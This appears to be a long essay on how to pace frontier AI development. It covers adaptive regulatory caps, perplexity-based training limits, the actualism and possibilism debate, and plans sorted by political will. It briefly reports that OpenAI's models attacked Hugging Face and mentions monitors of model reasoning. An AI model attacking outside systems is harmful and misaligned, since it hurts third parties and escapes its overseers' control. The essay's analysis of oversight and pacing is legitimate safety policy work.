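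The regulator also wants to carry out the adaptive plan when the second period comes. After good news, raising the cap brings society 3 and holding it brings 1. After bad news, the regulator gains nothing by raising the cap, because the firm bears a quarter of the harm and would stay at the pilot level anyway. Society would lose 1 either way. The regulator did not choose its later action to influence anyone's earlier behaviour, so it lacks the reason to change its mind that the developer had in the 3-5-4 example.

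### The two theorems

Let W(φ, F, U) be society's expected payoff over all periods when the regulator uses policy φ and the firm learns through process *F* and has preferences *U*. With θ for the true state of the technology and β for the discount factor,

W(φ, F, U) = E[Σ βᵗ⁻¹ v(θ, lₜ)].

The first theorem is that the adaptive speed limit, φ\*, has the best worst case:

min W(φ\*, F, U) ≥ min W(φ, F, U) for every policy φ,

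where each minimum covers every possible *F* and *U*. The result also holds if the regulator knows the firm's preferences and is unsure only about what it will learn.

The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of levels:

φ has the best worst case and is time-consistent if and only if φ = φ\*,

apart from payments that change nobody's choices. A policy is time-consistent in this sense if, whatever has happened so far, the regulator cannot switch to another policy that does at least as well against every possible firm and better against some.

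Koh and Sanguanmoo identify three ways a policy can fail this test. First, the firm may slow or speed up development to influence what the regulator does next. For example, a firm that expects the regulator to cut a tax whenever development stalls has a reason to stall. Second, the regulator may learn over time that it isn't dealing with certain kinds of firm, and then have no reason to keep a provision that was useful only against them. Third, once the technology has advanced, the regulator may no longer gain by following its plan, like the government that planned not to build levees but then found houses on the flood plain.

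The proof of the first theorem starts with a firm that knows only what the regulator knows. Against that firm, no policy can do better than the regulator would by running the technology itself, so that is the most any policy can guarantee. The harder step is showing that the speed limit never delivers less. A firm that always goes up to the cap follows the path the regulator would have chosen. A firm that stays below it must have learned something worrying, or want to keep the level low in case bad news arrives. Society gains from this caution too, because the firm is more willing to gamble than society is. In the example, a firm whose private tests showed the technology was harmful would skip the pilot, saving itself 0.5 and society 2.

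Koh and Sanguanmoo's second theorem is that any policy with the best worst case must have the same cap and must not penalise the firm for going up to it. A tax of 1.5 on the pilot, for instance, would exceed the firm's expected gain of 1.3, so the firm would do nothing and society would lose its gain of 0.4.

A subsidy can pass that test but is not time-consistent. Suppose the regulator pays the firm 1 to run the pilot. A firm that privately knows the technology is harmful runs it anyway, because the payment exceeds its loss of 0.5. If the firm always knows the truth, society's expected payoff is 0.4 with the subsidy and 1.6 without it. If the firm knows nothing extra, the subsidy makes no difference. The regulator would therefore cancel it. Koh and Sanguanmoo apply this reasoning backwards from the last period, removing such payments one at a time until only a cap with no payments below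 it remains.

### What the result assumes

The theorem shows only that no alternative to the cap is safer against every possible firm, so a regulator that thinks it knows which firm it faces could still be tempted to lift the cap. If the firm in the example privately knows that the technology is beneficial, going to full scale at once would bring society 6 instead of 4. The regulator would lift the cap if it believed the firm, but a firm that knew nothing would have the same reason to ask for the cap to be lifted.

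The regulator in the model also wants exactly what is good for society. It faces no elections and favours no company, so the model has no equivalent of the officials who relented over European deficits. The regulator can impose an infinite penalty, whereas the fines in current law are small compared with a leading developer's revenue.

Irreversibility is a reasonable assumption for published weights and for knowledge of how to build a model, but a company can stop selling or using a model whose weights it has kept private. If the firm in the example could return to zero after bad news, the adaptive cap would beat no limit by only 0.4, compared with 1.6 when it can't.

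The analysis assumes only one firm, so capping that firm caps the technology. But a rival outside the regulator's reach would keep scaling up while the regulator waited for evidence. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts the American lead over China at roughly four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models and algorithms. On that estimate, an American cap could hold back the most advanced AI for about a year without China's cooperation.

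Time can also help by giving people a chance to make a harmful technology safe. Both theorems still hold when this is taken into account, provided that making the technology safe gets no easier at larger scales. An adaptive cap also sets no deadline for finishing development, so it avoids the conflict Gan found between a ceiling on risk and a deadline.

Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them. They think the pause that the Future of Life Institute requested in 2023 looks premature in hindsight, because people learned a great deal from later models, which didn't cause significant harm.

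### Four ways to pace American developers

The AI Futures Project wrote its tentative proposals in less than a week, but they include practical details that the theory leaves out. The project would start with whatever the government could do immediately, then move towards rules that work better but need more preparation.

The simplest option is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to use all their computing power for serving customers, which would leave none for training. Companies could stockpile training data before the pause began, and their staff could still look for more efficient methods. This limit is fixed, so somebody has to decide when to lift it.

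A second option would set minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, since much work is both. The AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the results of their safety work and most of the code. A company that used its safety share to improve its models would then pay for all of the work and give its competitors the benefit. The government would measure how fast capabilities were rising and change the shares accordingly. It might start the safety minimum at 5% and raise it once the arrangement was working.

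Instead of minimum shares, a rule could allow companies to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days takes the same form. The limit on how capable these models can be rises automatically as newer models age. The rule also has more effect when progress is faster. Researchers' tools would be 10 points behind the best models if models gained 10 points on some scale in nine months, and 40 points behind if they gained 40. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development can accept the rule because they expect it to make little difference. But nine months is long enough only if someone finds a model's faults in that time, and the limit would rise even if nobody did.

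The AI Futures Project considers it ideal to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company's work over the next period, and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe per month. Companies could go faster when they had strong evidence of safety. They could also gain room to proceed by taking precautions that wouldn't help them under a simple speed limit, such as withdrawing a misaligned model or choosing a less efficient design that is easier to monitor. The AI Futures Project calls 1% enormously high, but doubts that companies could easily stay below even that during very rapid progress.

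It also warns that under this option, companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and a hostile government could use a subjective test to punish a company it disliked. Officials can bend a rule about shares of computing power too, but an outsider can more easily check whether a company gave customers 70% than prove that an assessor's judgement was biased.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

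OpenAI's proposals rely partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. If it assigns probability *p* to the token that does come next, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the average loss. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability is expressed as a minimum perplexity.

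In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist disclosed how the company's perplexity figure had changed over time and argued for a shared measure. He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. Perplexity also has an advantage over a limit on computing power, because it falls whether the improvement comes from more chips or from better methods. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considers it much better than computing power alone for this reason.

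Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the passage. In it, Pachocki expects transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he doesn't know what they will be. If these are natural logarithms, a model in that range typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

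This is an if-then commitment that several companies would share. It resembles the promise Anthropic made in 2023 and withdrew, except that the threshold is a number instead of a dangerous ability. A number makes it harder to dispute whether a model has reached the threshold, but developers could still dispute whether they had met the milestone.

Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman set out a broader version in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They would limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) reports that companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each limit, and that the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and as people became more capable. Both conditions for loosening the limits would be harder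 to verify than Pachocki's milestone.

### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with Anthropic's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic warns a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Companies could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

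Lorica points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that among models with downloadable weights and the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that figure held for the leading companies, a limit on perplexity could at most roughly halve the pace of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies under a limit would put more effort into the other stages of training.

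Companies could also game the measure. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) describe an extreme case in which a developer builds a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite on any text that included one, and it would never reach the limit. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler changes to the data or training method might be hard even to classify as cheating.

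The choice of tokens also changes a model's perplexity, even when nobody is trying to cheat. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of one in sixteen. If the word is a single token, the perplexity is 16. If it is two tokens with a probability of one quarter each, the perplexity is 4, although the prediction is equally good. Davidmanheim writes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look closer to any fixed limit. A limit per token would therefore restrict Anthropic first, so both companies have a stake in how the industry defines the measure. Scoring all models per character on a shared set of texts would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could create such a set fairly easily.

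Larsen and colleagues are more worried about what happens when the limit rises. Companies could keep discovering better training methods while they waited, then use them all at once, so a six-month hold could be followed by six months' worth of progress in a few weeks. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can choose how far the firm advances in each period and when, so it would avoid such a jump if it thought it dangerous. Developers who adopt Pachocki's limits could prevent one by agreeing beforehand on a small maximum step. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research into better methods. Even without that restriction, they judge the proposal worth adopting if a reasonable third party applied it, because a delay is useful unless the later catch-up does more harm than the delay did good.

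Anthropic may soon offer its own design. In October, the company set a deadline of January 15, 2027 for publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development and promised an explanation if it decided not to publish, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Raising a limit for bad reasons

| Design | Measure | How the limit moves | Is a fresh decision needed? |
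|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit | Level of the technology | With evidence about harm and benefit | Yes, in every period |
| AI Futures Project: pause | Share of computing power that serves customers | It stays fixed | Yes, to end the pause |
| AI Futures Project: minimum shares | Shares for customers and safety research | Officials adjust the shares as capabilities change | Yes, for each adjustment |
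| AI Futures Project: older models only | Months since a model finished training | Automatically, as models age | No |
| AI Futures Project: maximum risk | Assessors' estimates of risk | The permitted pace follows the estimates, and officials can change the maximum | Yes, at each assessment |
| Pachocki's common limits | Perplexity and other measurements | In steps, after each safety milestone | Yes, on whether developers have met the milestone and where the next limit goes |
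| Altman and Brockman's evolving limits | AI capability relative to people | With confidence in safety and with human ability | Yes, for each change |

The main objection to adjustable limits is that almost every design that responds to evidence of danger needs somebody to judge that evidence, often while a company is waiting to proceed. A company that wants to continue past a fixed limit has to break a rule in public, but if the limit is adjustable, it can ask for an increase, which looks like the system working as intended. Many small increases could then add up, as in the example of the ten small releases.

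If the pilot in the two-period example gives no clear answer, the chance that the technology is beneficial remains 40%, and society would want the cap to stay at 1. An official who counted less than two-thirds of the harm would raise it to 3. If the pilot clearly showed that the technology was harmful, even an official who shared the firm's values would have no reason to raise the cap. Inconclusive evidence therefore leaves officials open to pressure, as it does the staff who test models.

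Some reasons for raising a limit have nothing to do with whether the technology has become safer. For example, the AI Futures Project would consider raising its maximum risk if China sped up. That can be sensible, but it also gives companies a reason to exaggerate how close China is. If officials had to state separately how dangerous the technology was and how much they were conceding to competition, outsiders could at least see which had changed.

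A fixed number only partly answers the objection. It can be wrong, as the Bank of England's unemployment threshold was, and its makers can abandon it, as Anthropic did. The second theorem suggests that being able to change a limit is harmless if the person changing it wants what the public wants. For AI, that makes it more important to fix in advance who judges whether the limit should change than to fix the number itself. Independent assessors whom the company cannot choose or dismiss would help, and so would a rule that the limit stays where it is unless they find positive evidence of safety.

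Making a cap harder to raise than to lower also has a drawback. In the two-period example, a cap that could never rise would leave society with a payoff of −0.4, worse than banning the technology from the start. The AI Futures Project's nine-month rule partly avoids both problems because it loosens without anyone's permission and no company can speed it up. Officials could use a rule like that as the default and keep the power to tighten it after a serious incident. They would then need a new decision only to slow development further, but companies would resist that decision most.

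## Planning for leaders who will not pause

Even a well-designed limit fails if leaders decide to continue past it. A sophisticated planner, unlike a naive one, allows for this possibility and may choose a plan that looks worse in theory but depends less on anyone's resolve.

### The break-even rule

Suppose stopping AI development early is worth 6 and stopping later is worth 10, because researchers would know more by then. Planning to stop later but never doing so is worth 0. If the chance of follow-through is *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* on average, so it is better than stopping early only if *p* is above 60%. The naive planner always waits, because they assume they will follow through and so compare 10 with 6.

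The 60% depends on how bad it is to miss the later stop. If an early stop is worth *E*, a later one *L* and a missed one *N*, waiting is better only if

p > (E − N)/(L − N).

| What happens if the later stop never comes | Value | Follow-through needed to justify waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Good safeguards limit the damage | 3 | 43% |
| The planner gains nothing | 0 | 60% |
| A disaster follows | −20 | 87% |

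The rule also assumes that the planner can get an early stop just by choosing it, which is rarely true. Suppose a campaign for an early stop has a 20% chance of success, and a later stop has a 40% chance of being carried out. Waiting is worth 4. Campaigning first is worth 4.4, because the later stop remains possible if the campaign fails. But if a failed campaign makes people less willing to listen next time, and cuts the later chance to 30%, campaigning first is worth only 3.6.

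A planner can also try to make follow-through more likely. If setting up enforcement reduces the payoff by 1 but raises the chance of follow-through from 40% to 75%, waiting is worth 6.5, slightly more than a guaranteed early stop.

### Professor Procrastinate

Philosophers debate what a person ought to do when facing a similar choice. Holly Smith devised the standard example in 1978, and Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed a version of it in 1986. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. She is able to write the comments, but if she agrees to do it, she won't. If she agrees and writes them, the student will get a first-rate job. If she declines, the student will get mediocre comments from somebody else and a second-rate job.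 If she agrees and never writes them, the student will get no job.

| Professor Procrastinate | A developer | Value in the example above |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees and writes the comments | Continues to the threshold, then pauses | 10 |
| Declines | Stops now | 6 |
| Agrees and doesn't write them | Continues past the threshold | 0 |

Possibilists think she ought to agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of actions she could take. Actualists think she ought to decline, because the student would in fact be better off if she did.

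Someone who follows possibilism can take a first step that leads to the worst outcome, as when a reviewer agrees to provide comments and never writes them. Possibilists reply that she has a duty to agree and write the comments, but that, given that she won't write them, she should decline. Some of them, including Fred Feldman, also accept that a friend who knows her habits should advise her to decline, even though they think this advice misstates her duty. Possibilists and actualists can therefore agree about what an adviser should recommend. This matters for AI policy because most people who write pause plans are advisers who can't order a pause.

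Actualism seems to excuse people too easily. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could kill nobody on either day. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one today. A company could use the same reasoning to argue that it need not promise a pause because it would not keep the promise.

Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, but they think that what someone ought to do depends on which options one compares. Procrastinate ought to agree and write the comments if the options cover both steps, but she ought to decline if the only question is whether to agree. They therefore reject the principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. By their reasoning, a developer that won't pause at the threshold ought to continue to the threshold and then pause, yet ought not to continue. One objection is that someone who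 has to act today needs to know which of these verdicts to act on.

According to a group of views called securitism, what people should do depends on what they can ensure now. If Procrastinate could guarantee the comments by deciding today to write them, her laziness is no excuse for declining. If nothing she decides today would change what she does next week, she should plan around her laziness. A chief executive who could bind the company today therefore can't treat its later weakness as a fixed fact, but an outside researcher may have to. The philosopher Travis Timmerman defends a compromise called hybridism, which includes a practical "ought" that allows for a person's failings. In this practical sense, people sometimes ought to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later. Critics of a company could likewise plan for its failure to pause and still blame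 it for that failure.

Possibilism also has trouble explaining why people should guard against their own weaknesses. Apathetic Andy, another character in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, could play video games tonight and give money to charity tomorrow, but he will give the money only if he spends tonight reading the philosopher Peter Singer. Possibilism permits the games because he could donate either way, while actualism requires the reading. Andy would be wrong to play the games on the grounds that he could still donate, and a company makes the same mistake when it sees no need for outside enforcement because it could pause without it.

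### Sorting plans by political will

In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI models safely when nobody fully trusts them, sorted plans for reducing AI risk by how much political will they need. The table simplifies his four main levels and adds preparations that would suit each.

| Plan | Who is willing to slow down | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| A | Major governments, through a strong international agreement | Inspections, and standards for resuming |
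| B | The US government, which treats time for safety work as a national priority | Domestic rules, and security against theft |
| C | The leading company, for as long as its lead lasts | A list of the safety work that most deserves a few extra months |
| D | A small group of staff in a company that is otherwise in a hurry | Safeguards that need little time or computing power |

This sorting shows that people who agree about the danger may recommend different work because they are preparing for different leaders. It also makes it harder to present a plan for one level as though it would work at another. A few worried employees would have little use for inspection equipment, and a government willing to stop for years could do much more than fund quick safeguards.

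### Stopping while it is still possible

Some people who doubt that anyone will stop later want a stop now. Lifland and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favour an early halt, though not only for this reason. In August 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving argued that nobody at a leading company should be working on more capable models. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* quotes Irving as saying that if one company stopped, it would be easier for others to stop, and that the case for a company stopping alone depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz did not yet agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier.

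Doubting that leaders will pause later does not make an early pause achievable. The leaders who would refuse at the threshold are mostly the same people who would have to agree today, and they already face pressure from rivals and investors. An advocate of stopping now therefore needs a reason to think it is easier now than it will be later. One possible reason is that companies will have more to lose later, when their models bring in more revenue and more customers rely on them. Another is that a recent accident has the public's attention. But the evidence of danger is likely to become stronger, which could make a later pause easier to defend.

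An early stop may also use up time that would be more valuable later. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes about this in a personal capacity, cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects research to slow during a pause, and thinks limits on computing power could hold for at least a few years. If a pause can't last much longer than that, starting it while models are weak leaves less time to study the models that matter most.

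Delay could also mean more deaths, because safe advanced AI might prevent deaths from disease and other causes. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year and the risk of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. He calculates that even if safe superintelligence removed both risks, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years. The calculation assumes that everyone stops and can resume sensibly, so it supports a well-run pause more than a partial one.

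### Building the brakes

Carlsmith particularly emphasizes "building the brakes", his term for gaining the ability to slow down before anyone knows whether it will be necessary. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for much the same thing. This strategy suits planners who think leaders might pause together if they had the means.

The AI Futures Project worked out an international version in its scenario Plan A, which shares its name with Greenblatt's most cooperative level. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes how the United States and China would take joint control of new AI chips, find the existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side could inspect. The project estimates that they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready, so governments that waited for the trigger before starting on it would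 have to trust each other for that long or postpone the pause.

Companies need legal preparation too. The policy analyst Samuel Hammond, whom Mowshowitz quotes, suggests using the Defense Production Act, which lets the US government approve certain agreements between companies. An industry group with a narrow exemption from antitrust law could fund outside testing and enforce a procedure for coordinated delays. Having the exemption in place would remove one excuse for not pausing, since Alaga and Schuett had warned that an agreement to pause might be illegal.

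Plan A takes a possibilist view of America, assuming it makes only good decisions, and an actualist view of other countries, including China, assuming they act in their own interests and cheat when cheating benefits them. This is a reasonable way to show what a wise government could achieve, but it gives no reason to expect one. *Introducing Plan A* defends the exercise with Milton Friedman's idea that a crisis favours whoever has a plausible plan ready. The LessWrong post *plan a by ai 2040* judges, with low confidence, that warning signs are roughly on course to frighten governments into a deal of this kind. It adds that AI could eventually help enforce promises between countries, but will still be poor at this when the deal has to begin.

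Giving leaders a way to pause makes them more likely to follow through only if they were held back by not having one. It won't persuade a leader who wants to continue. Carlsmith also doubts that rival countries could easily agree on when to resume. An international body would have to examine the safety case for a new model, which might require access to a country's most valuable technical secrets. If some of the body's staff came from the rival country, the government would probably assume that those secrets would leak. Governments may hesitate to begin a pause if they can't see how it would end. Carlsmith's other main worry is that a system powerful enough to control AI across the world could give a few people too much power.

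### Safeguards for a developer in a hurry

Greenblatt's Plan D assumes that the company won't make large sacrifices for safety. Staff who care about the danger would then focus on measures that need little computing power and cause little delay, such as having one model monitor another's work. Karnofsky similarly looks for the most risk reduction per unit of harm to the business.

Suppose a cheap safeguard would remove 20% of the risk and has a 90% chance of adoption, while a long pause would remove 80% of the risk but has a 10% chance of happening. On average, the safeguard removes 18% of the risk and the pause removes 8%. The pause would remove more risk on average if its chance of happening exceeded 22.5%.

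Planners can often pursue both, and good safeguards make a missed pause less harmful. But if leaders treat the safeguard as a reason not to pause, part of the benefit is lost. If there were a 10% chance that leaders would follow through on the pause, the safeguard would be worth having even if it ruled out the pause, but at 40% it would not be, because the pause would remove 32% of the risk on average, more than the safeguard would.

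Karnofsky also sees a political advantage in cheap measures, because legislators find it easier to require what companies already do. His case depends on risk falling gradually as safeguards improve. He rejects the view that the world will either adopt dramatically better safety measures or face almost certain disaster. People who hold that view would say the safeguard barely reduces risk, in which case its 90% chance of adoption matters little. Some of them would give up technical safety work and campaign only for a ban. Carlsmith thinks this is a mistake, because such work could help in many futures, with or without a pause.

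### Transparency in place of promises

When Karnofsky defended the removal of Anthropic's pause commitment, he wrote that he did not believe such a policy would lead any frontier company to unilaterally pause or slow down significantly. He therefore saw little harm in companies admitting this. He wanted them to publish risk reports and achievable safety goals instead of making promises. Outsiders could compare the results, and companies with poor reports would feel pressure to improve them.

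Two claims support this position. The first is that companies won't pause alone. By itself, this sounds like Procrastinate's excuse, because Karnofsky was helping to decide what one of those companies would promise. The second is that pausing alone would usually be unwise. A possibilist could accept this claim too, because it is a judgement about what the company should do.

Karnofsky admitted that nothing in the new policy forces a company to write good reports. Their quality depends on staff who care and outsiders who notice. A company that neither wants to pause nor fears criticism could publish a few pages with little substance.

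Even a promise that nobody expects a company to keep can be useful to outsiders, because they can try to hold the company to it. A risk report can show them that a model is dangerous, but it gives them no such promise. In a August 2026 letter that Mowshowitz reproduces, Senator Bernie Sanders demanded that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta pause AI development. He reminded Meta that it had said it would "stop development" if it could not mitigate a critical risk, and OpenAI that it had said it would "halt further development" until it had strong safeguards. He also quoted Anthropic's 2023 commitment, which the company had withdrawn six months earlier. Sanders added that he and his Senate colleagues would act if the companies did nothing.

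### When expecting no pause helps prevent one

All four strategies start from an estimate of what leaders will do, and that estimate can affect what the leaders do. Carlsmith explains the danger with a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only by cooperating, but either can catch a hare alone. Each should go after the stag only if the other will, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma each player's best choice is the same whatever the other does.

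In his example, a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% chance if its rival does, and a 10% chance if neither rushes. To complete the example, suppose survival is worth 10 to a country if it leads the new world order, 4 if its rival leads, and 7 if they share power. Extinction is worth 0, and if both countries rush, each is equally likely to finish first.

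| | Rival slows down | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Country slows down** | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| **Country rushes** | 5.0 | 3.3 |

With these values, slowing down is better only if the chance that the rival will slow down is above about 57%. If the rival sees its own position in the same way, the outcome depends only on what each side expects the other to do. If both put the chance at 50%, both rush and find their low expectations confirmed, but if both put it at 65%, they slow down and are much better off.

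Doubt that a pause will happen can also weaken a pause plan within one country. Officials who expect no pause have little reason to pay for inspectors, and when AI development reaches the threshold for pausing, the lack of inspectors becomes another reason to continue.

This objection has limits, and Carlsmith accepts Karnofsky's point that some developers may not believe in the danger and will rush whatever they expect others to do. Hoping they will stop won't slow them down, and a careful developer that trusted them to stop might lose its lead. Exaggerating the chance of a pause is also risky because it encourages people to wait for one. If the true chance is 30%, someone who believes it is 70% will turn down an early stop worth 6 for a plan that is actually worth 3.

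A developer can avoid part of the problem by offering to stop if named rivals also stop and outsiders can verify the halt. The offer is honest even if the developer thinks its rivals will refuse. Karnofsky's position is compatible with this. He would not want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems when an industry-wide pause looked possible, and he argued that a company in the lead is a more credible advocate of a joint halt than one that is behind. He also expected officials to conclude from the end of Anthropic's promise either that companies' talk of safety means little or that governments can't leave safety to companies. He thought both conclusions were mostly true.

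If the person rewriting a leading company's policy predicts that no company will pause alone, rivals can reasonably take this as a sign of what that company intends, whereas the same prediction from an outside commentator is only a forecast. Developers that want others to believe a joint pause is possible therefore need to publicise their offer to pause if others do at least as clearly as their refusal to stop alone.

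### How much the autumn of 2026 should change the estimate

OpenAI had already faced something close to a real test in August. According to Mowshowitz, it declared that its Astra model had reached the critical threshold, the level at which it had promised to halt. It locked the model down, took extra precautions and slowed development. But it did not want an extended pause, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, still intended to release Astra soon. OpenAI may have kept its promise if the safeguards were good enough, which outsiders could not easily judge. The episode suggests that a company will accept a short interruption when it reaches a threshold, but it is little evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

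Anthropic's summer pause, OpenAI's September pause and Anthropic's November delay should greatly raise the estimated probability that a leading developer will stop some work for a few weeks.

Planners should raise their estimate of a long pause only modestly. Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the delay does not affect the models Anthropic already sells, so the company could keep earning money from them. Suppose someone in August saw a 10% chance that a leading developer would stop for six months or more while its rivals continued. A developer willing to do that might be 80% likely to make a delay like Anthropic's, but one unwilling to do it might still be 40% likely to, because a short delay costs little and attracts good publicity. The delay is then twice as likely from a developer willing to stop for longer, which raises the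 estimate from 10% to about 18%. These figures are guesses, but the estimate would remain far below 60% unless short delays were very unusual among developers that would refuse long ones.

The estimate for a joint pause should probably rise by more. By the end of November, the heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for limits on their competitors as well as themselves. In a stag hunt, such signals help by making each side more confident that the other will cooperate. But asking for a limit is much easier than obeying one, and neither the White House Accord nor any US federal law yet defines when a company must stop. Amodei also still rejects a general pause.

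Anthropic's decision in January on whether to extend its delay could be more informative. Suppose Anthropic held back training for several more months while a rival released a stronger model. If a developer willing to make a long pause had a 50% chance of doing that, and any other developer only 5%, the estimated probability that Anthropic is willing to make a long pause would rise from 18% to about 69%. Outsiders would learn much less if Anthropic started on schedule, because it might have finished the work.
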